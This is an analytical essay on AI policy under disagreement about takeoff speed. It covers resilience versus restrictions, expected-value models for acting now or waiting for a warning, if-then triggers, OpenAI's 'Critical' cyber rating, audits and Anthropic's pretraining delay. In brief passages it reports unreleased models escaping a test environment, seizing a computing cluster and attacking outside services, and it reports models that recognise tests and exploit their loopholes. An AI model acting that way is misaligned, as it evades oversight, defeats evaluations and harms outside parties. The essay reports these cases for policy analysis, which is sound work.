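Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative to restrictions is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, people improved software and paid researchers to report flaws, but did not restrict access to computers. For biological weapons, the May essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

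The essay contrasts this with nuclear nonproliferation, which has needed decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. It has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The essay argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because its main methods are widely known, so a cheaper way to train models could make a nonproliferation policy fail all at once.

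Hardly anyone opposes resilience. Toner and colleagues call it a low-regret option, IFP recommends investing in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and Plan A relies on such defences too. People disagree about whether resilience can replace restrictions. A July 2026 essay in Persuasion argues that even pre-release evaluations and export controls fall far short, because companies are trying to build autonomous AI that could overpower a country's security institutions. Someone who believes this probably won't trust better software and DNA screening to stop such AI.

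Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale people can't match, and that defenders benefited because they could use the same tools. But those tools search only when someone runs them. IFP describes a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Resilience could limit the damage from such attacks, but defending against them is a different problem from stopping a human criminal who has a better tool.

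People who worry mainly about misuse disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how well restrictions and defences work, whereas people who worry about AI takeover also disagree with them about how likely it is. Some resilience policies also depend on which forecast is right. A summary of the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes measures that help on any trajectory from those that assume people will remain in control of AI.

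### Whether the shared policies are enough

The policies both camps support are mostly the less costly and less restrictive ones, so critics reasonably ask what these policies would achieve in a fast takeoff. Disclosure would reveal an intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it. Toner and colleagues themselves say more work is needed to find policies sufficient for the most extreme scenarios.

Supporters reply that governments need these policies before they can do anything stronger. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) compares the AI industry to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal, and hardly any instruments to show its speed or the condition of its engine. Clark thinks IFP's proposals would add some of the missing parts. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists to start building the institutions to govern it, because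 building them will take years.

The comparison to instruments and a brake fits IFP's list better than the Asterisk essay's. Audits, whistleblowers and government experts mainly provide information. IFP also wants to develop technology for verifying what happens inside data centres, including one fully verifiable data centre. Countries would need that technology before they could enforce an agreement to slow down, though neither list would create the political will to do it.

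How much this matters depends on the shared policies' other benefits. Suppose the policies are worth 7 in a fast takeoff if governments use them to slow development in time, but only 1 otherwise, and that they lose 0.3 in a slow takeoff. A should support them even if governments will never use them to slow development. B should support them only if the chance of governments doing so in time is at least 78%. But if the policies do enough good in a slow takeoff to cover their costs, B should support them whatever that chance is. This is plausible for audits and government expertise, but much less so for a specially built verifiable data centre.

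Governments have been slow to adopt even the cheaper policies that both camps want. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours. They think officials find it easier to restrict a few companies than to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. However, FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an executive order that creates a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of AI models. This should improve government expertise, but it won't give the public much of the information that the two camps asked for.

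### Changes during 2026

Neither camp reversed its position in 2026, but the AI Futures Project made its own much more specific. *AI 2027* described a dangerous future, while Plan A recommends a way to avoid it. Since then, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to match the rules, instead of waiting for an agreement. His shorter-term proposals also include whistleblower protection and more government expertise, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor had already endorsed.

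Narayanan and Kapoor continued to oppose licensing and limits on open-weight models. In their May essay, they acknowledge that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. This is a small concession at most, since they had already accepted limited exceptions to their case against nonproliferation in their 2025 essay.

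In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have also publicly supported managing the pace. IFP points out that the word is vague enough to cover many policies. IFP's own proposal would apply only to research activities that cross a danger threshold, and would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from those activities to safety research, new applications or serving customers.

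IFP thinks concrete thresholds might allow the camps to compromise, because some of their disagreement is about whether AI research can accelerate enough to reach them. Someone who doubts that it can gives up little by agreeing to a limit they expect nobody to reach, unless they fear, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that governments would keep expanding their powers to enforce it.

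## What evidence would justify acting on a contested forecast

A policy that applies only after AI research crosses a threshold lets a government wait before paying for it. Waiting saves that cost if takeoff turns out to be slow, but if takeoff is fast, the warning may come too late. Suppose, for illustration, that acting now is worth +10 in a fast takeoff and −1 in a slow one, as full preparation was for A and B. Waiting is worth +8 if takeoff is fast and a warning comes in time, and 0 otherwise. It yields 8 instead of 10 because a late start achieves less. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, and q is the probability that a fast takeoff would give a timely warning:

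acting now = 11p − 1

waiting = 8pq

Acting now is therefore better when q is below (11p − 1) / 8p.

| Probability of a fast takeoff | When acting now is better |
|---|---|
| 5% (B) | Never |
| 10% | If q is below 12.5% |
| 15% | If q is below 54% |
| 20% | If q is below 75% |
| 25% | If q is below 87.5% |
| 60% (A) | Always |

A should act now and B should wait, however good the warnings are. The quality of the warnings affects the choice only for people who put the probability of a fast takeoff between about 9% and 33%. A minister who pools A's and B's forecasts is in that range. If the minister uses the plain average, 32.5%, acting now is better unless q is above 99%. If the minister uses the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%, acting now is better only if q is below about 81%. The pooling method made no difference when waiting meant doing nothing, but it can change the decision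 when the minister can wait for a warning.

The dispute about takeoff also affects q, the chance of a timely warning. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff would last a few months and happen inside one company will expect little warning, while someone who thinks even a fast takeoff would need new factories and data centres will expect plenty. Suppose one official gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and a timely warning a 30% chance. Acting now is then worth 2.3 and waiting 0.72, so this official would act now. A second official gives 12% and 80%, which makes acting now worth 0.32 and waiting 0.77, so this official would wait. But if the second official accepted the first one's 30% for the warning, waiting would be worth only 0.29, and both would act now even though they still disagreed about takeoff.

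### Whether a warning would come in time

A warning is useful only if a sign of takeoff appears early enough, officials believe it, and their response takes effect before the danger arrives. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of a useful warning, q, is only about 73%. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance should then act now, even though they are optimistic about every step.

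One reason to be less optimistic is that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. Officials may also doubt a sign that experts interpret in opposite ways, as A and B would.

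Some warnings will be false. If a quarter of slow takeoffs would produce a convincing false alarm, and responding to one meant a loss of 1, then for someone at 20%, acting now would be better whenever q is below 87.5%, up from 75% without false alarms.

### How much proof to ask for

Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The writers included Sayash Kapoor and Tom Davidson, who has modelled software intelligence explosions for Forethought, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. People with very different views of takeoff thus contributed to the same statement of the problem, but their report makes no policy recommendations.

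One response is to ask for strong evidence before acting. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that policymakers should value both rigorous evidence and scientific consensus, the general agreement experts reach as evidence accumulates. He found no established process for forming such a consensus on AI policy and wants the NeurIPS conference to start one, modelled on the UN's climate panel. That panel's authors debate until they agree, and where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities.

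Such a process would help ministers even if the experts never agreed, because it would show exactly where they disagreed. Requiring consensus before acting on takeoff would be too demanding, since Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance. Whether action is justified also depends on what officials accept as evidence. In health policy they usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also use theoretical forecasts. Nobody can run a trial of takeoff or observe it before it starts, so the health standard would rule out preparing for it in advance.

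Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence systematically favours delay. Companies disclose what suits them, researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart on the tenth. Even if every flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row, so the record was weak evidence of safety. Several years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence about a takeoff that hasn't begun.

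Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. Researchers had already linked smoking to cancer in large numbers of patients when the tobacco industry asked for more certainty, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeoff.

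The opposite response is precaution, which means restricting a potentially catastrophic technology before anyone has proved that it causes harm. In the strictest version, developers would have to prove that their systems are safe. No developer could prove that its research will never lead to a fast takeoff, so this standard would forbid the research indefinitely. Precaution also has the drawbacks that Sarma and colleagues describe. People easily underweight these because they are diffuse, delayed and less vivid than a catastrophe.

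The evidence required for a policy should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If officials always needed proof of danger, they would never act on a contested forecast. Requiring developers to prove safety in every case would mean they were always restricted.

### Cost, reversibility and lead time

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to introduce process rules, because these produce the missing information. The worst likely result of requiring developers to register every system that costs more than a certain amount to build would be some unnecessary paperwork.

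The distinction is a useful guide, but a process rule can still be very burdensome. For example, a required audit could delay every new model by six months.

A policy that governments can easily reverse needs less evidence. When the alternative is never acting, A and B's payoffs justify full preparation at any probability above 9%. If the government could drop the policy as soon as takeoff proved slow, losing 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 2% and B would also support full preparation. Governments often keep emergency powers long after the emergency, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main worries. Writing an expiry date into the law makes a promise to reverse the policy more believable. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, since a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

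The standard also depends on lead time. Suppose a policy takes three years to set up and a fast takeoff would give one year's warning. Waiting is then the same as never acting, so a probability above 9% justifies starting now. If officials could set up the same policy in three months, and so had an 80% chance of finishing in time after a warning, they should start now only if the probability is above 22%. Slow projects therefore need to start on weaker evidence than quick ones, although people tend to ask for the most proof before starting long, ambitious projects.

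Governments can often avoid this difficulty by preparing a policy long before they use it. Toner and colleagues recommend "break-glass plans" for rapid improvements in AI. Writing a plan costs little, and officials can require much stronger evidence before they carry it out. The table applies these considerations to several policies, using rough judgements of their costs.

| Policy | Cost if takeoff is slow | Reversibility | Lead time | Evidence needed |
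|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports on AI research automation | Low | Easy | Months | A plausible risk |
| Technology for verifying a future agreement | Moderate | Easy, but the money is gone | Years | A plausible risk, since a warning may come too late |
| Extra safeguards on a new model | Low to moderate | Easy | Weeks | Tests that fail to rule out a serious danger |
| Ban on publishing powerful models' weights | High | Easy for the ban, impossible for a published model | Months | Tests that show a serious danger |
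| International slowdown | Very high | Hard | Years | Strong signs of a takeoff, though preparation can start earlier |

AI companies have already applied the standard in the third row. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof of danger, but the safeguards were a small burden compared with the possible harm and could be removed later.

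### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

In an if-then commitment, a government or company names an observation in advance, called a trigger, and says what it will do if it occurs. Governments already use such rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether the trigger will ever occur can still agree on the response, because those who think it unlikely expect the commitment to impose little burden.

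Suppose A and B are considering two triggers for full preparation, one sensitive and one strict. The sensitive trigger would give a timely warning in 80% of fast takeoffs and a false alarm in 25% of slow ones, compared with 50% and 5% for the strict trigger. As before, responding has a value of 8 after a timely warning and −1 after a false alarm.

| Plan | A (60%) | B (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5.6 | −0.45 |
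| Sensitive trigger | 3.74 | 0.08 |
| Strict trigger | 2.38 | 0.15 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Both forecasters prefer either trigger to never acting. A would rather act now, but if B can block that, a trigger is the best A can get. They would argue mainly about how sensitive the trigger should be, because A fears missing a takeoff and B fears false alarms.

B must also be willing to respond when the alarm comes. At that point a response gains 8 or loses 1, so it is worthwhile if B's probability has reached about 11%. Getting there from 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. The sensitive trigger has a ratio of 3.2 and the strict one 10, so B would respond to either. METR's report that progress at Anthropic has doubled would not be enough by itself if its ratio is only 1.75. By this measure, bringing B into a joint response takes much weaker evidence than bringing B close to A's forecast.

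Real triggers are harder to specify. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their longer timelines when AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or when it has largely automated more than 50% of AI research. The date of the first trigger depends on the success rate required. METR's latest results put the 50% time horizon at about one work week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach two weeks around March 2027. But GPT-5's 80% horizon was only about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, requiring 80% success would postpone the trigger by about nine months. The second trigger is ambiguous too, because "50% of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the spending.

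Both triggers also suit timelines better than takeoff speed, because the rival takeoff models all predict that AI will do more of the research. A trigger for takeoff has to be an observation that A and B agree is much more likely before a fast takeoff than before a slow one, such as software efficiency growing faster and faster while inputs hold steady.

Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating milestones as automatic triggers for a response. AI has passed professional examinations, saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and spread to consumers very quickly, yet policy didn't change dramatically after any single milestone. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

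Hardly any government had promised to do anything when AI passed those milestones, so this record is weaker evidence against if-then commitments than it seems. It shows that officials won't respond just because a result is impressive. A sensible compromise would make only the least burdensome responses automatic. For example, crossing a threshold could immediately require a company to give inspectors more access and require the government to decide within 60 days whether to do more. The agreement could also name observations that would end a policy, such as two years without further acceleration, so that B would have something to gain from being right.

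Some triggers would be useful whichever forecaster is right. Chan and colleagues would be significantly concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while AI-generated research contained more defects. They use "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. A growing gap would be dangerous in a fast takeoff and a good reason to act even in a slow one.

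### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such arrangements are still voluntary. Under its framework, OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models and decides in advance which safeguards each rating requires. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only "High".

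According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra* (2026), a skilled researcher may need weeks to find one unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser, and as long again to turn it into a working attack. OpenAI said that Astra could do both without a person directing every step. Astra's Critical rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development, not just before release.

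OpenAI released the model within days. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the release on 4 September and added that OpenAI had paused the model a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols. OpenAI had committed to adding safeguards to a "Critical" model, not to withholding it, so the release alone does not show that the trigger failed. The pause suggests that OpenAI's safety rules affected its actions.

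A more serious weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards. Outside support for the rating came three months after the release. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute concluded that this supported the Critical rating. But it had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test couldn't show whether those safeguards were good enough to justify the release.

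A and B could both accept a cyber trigger like this one, because it depends on what a model can do now. A trigger for takeoff is harder to design. A company can test in a few days whether a model finds flaws in browsers, but it may need months of measurements to establish that research is accelerating. In a fast takeoff, those months would use up much of the time left to respond. Toner and colleagues report that several companies already treat the ability to automate AI research as a reason for stronger safety measures, although the companies' frameworks are still early.

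### Policies that produce evidence

Governments can improve their chances of a timely warning by requiring or requesting better information. Suppose this would raise q, the chance of a timely warning, from 40% to 70%. For B, who would wait in any case, this is worth 8 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.12, or about an eighth of what full preparation would cost in a slow takeoff. For someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, it is worth 0.24. For someone who gives it a 20% chance, it is worth nothing by this calculation, because acting now is better at either value of q. A would also act now but still has a reason to want the information, since it might convince B.

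Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with detailed and sensitive figures for the government and a more general account for the public. The US government could start with informal requests, invited testimony and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's voluntary partnerships with companies. If these weren't enough, it could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. The European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 have made leading developers more transparent, but they reveal little about AI research automation. The EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

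For confidential reporting to governments, Chan and colleagues recommend four metrics: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert the research, the distribution of computing power among different uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. These would show how much companies rely on AI and whether they can still control it. None of them directly measures how fast AI is improving, so A and B would also need to know how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

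Some participants at CSET's workshop worried that a legal duty to disclose would make companies more guarded. Casper and colleagues think that companies without such a duty have a reason not to write down their concerns, because opposing lawyers could later use the documents in court. They quote legal advice warning companies about engineers who email their supervisors about a possible design fault. Both effects are plausible, but informal sharing is likely to be least reliable when a company has bad news. Governments could therefore require a few basic figures by law and ask for the rest informally.

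Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025 and the United States only one. Companies may fear that their disclosures will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. Their reply is fair if officials interpret the evidence well, which is more likely if they decide beforehand which results would justify stricter rules.

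The United States has since moved towards outside audits. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. These steps carry out a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

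How much the auditors help resolve the takeoff dispute will depend on what they can see and publish. METR had unusual access at Anthropic but could not publish much of its evidence. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures would provide even less evidence. Because the companies choose and pay their auditors, sceptics on either side could reasonably question a reassuring report.

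### Evidence that a policy works

Strong evidence of danger doesn't justify a policy that would do little about it. Suppose full preparation achieves only a share *e* of its expected benefit of 10 in a fast takeoff, but still costs 1 in a slow one. It is then better than never acting only if:

p > 1 / (1 + 10e)

If the policy is half as effective as expected, the threshold rises from 9% to 17%. If it is 6% as effective, the threshold is above 62%, and even A should oppose it.

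Anthropic's recent delay shows how much a policy's effect can differ from its apparent size. On 30 November 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research would continue. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The continuing research probably explains part of the difference, since any better methods staff find during the delay will improve the next model.

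The delay may still have been justified. Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment, and a company could make useful progress on both in six weeks without changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. To judge whether Anthropic succeeded, outsiders would need to know what it changed and whether the new protections stop attacks that the old ones missed. The estimate of two to three days also depends on a model of AI progress, and someone who expects a slow takeoff might calculate a different figure.

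Sarma and colleagues point out that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change the probability. They want forecasters to estimate how AI would develop under different policies, as the AI Futures Project did here. If A and B both published such estimates before a policy began, officials could see whether the two disagreed about the policy's effects as well as about takeoff.

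Companies can sometimes measure those effects directly. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company then gave its research teams access in a random order, it could compare teams that had the new model with teams that were still waiting. Anthropic would learn how much research it loses by waiting, and A and B would learn how much a better model speeds up building the next one.
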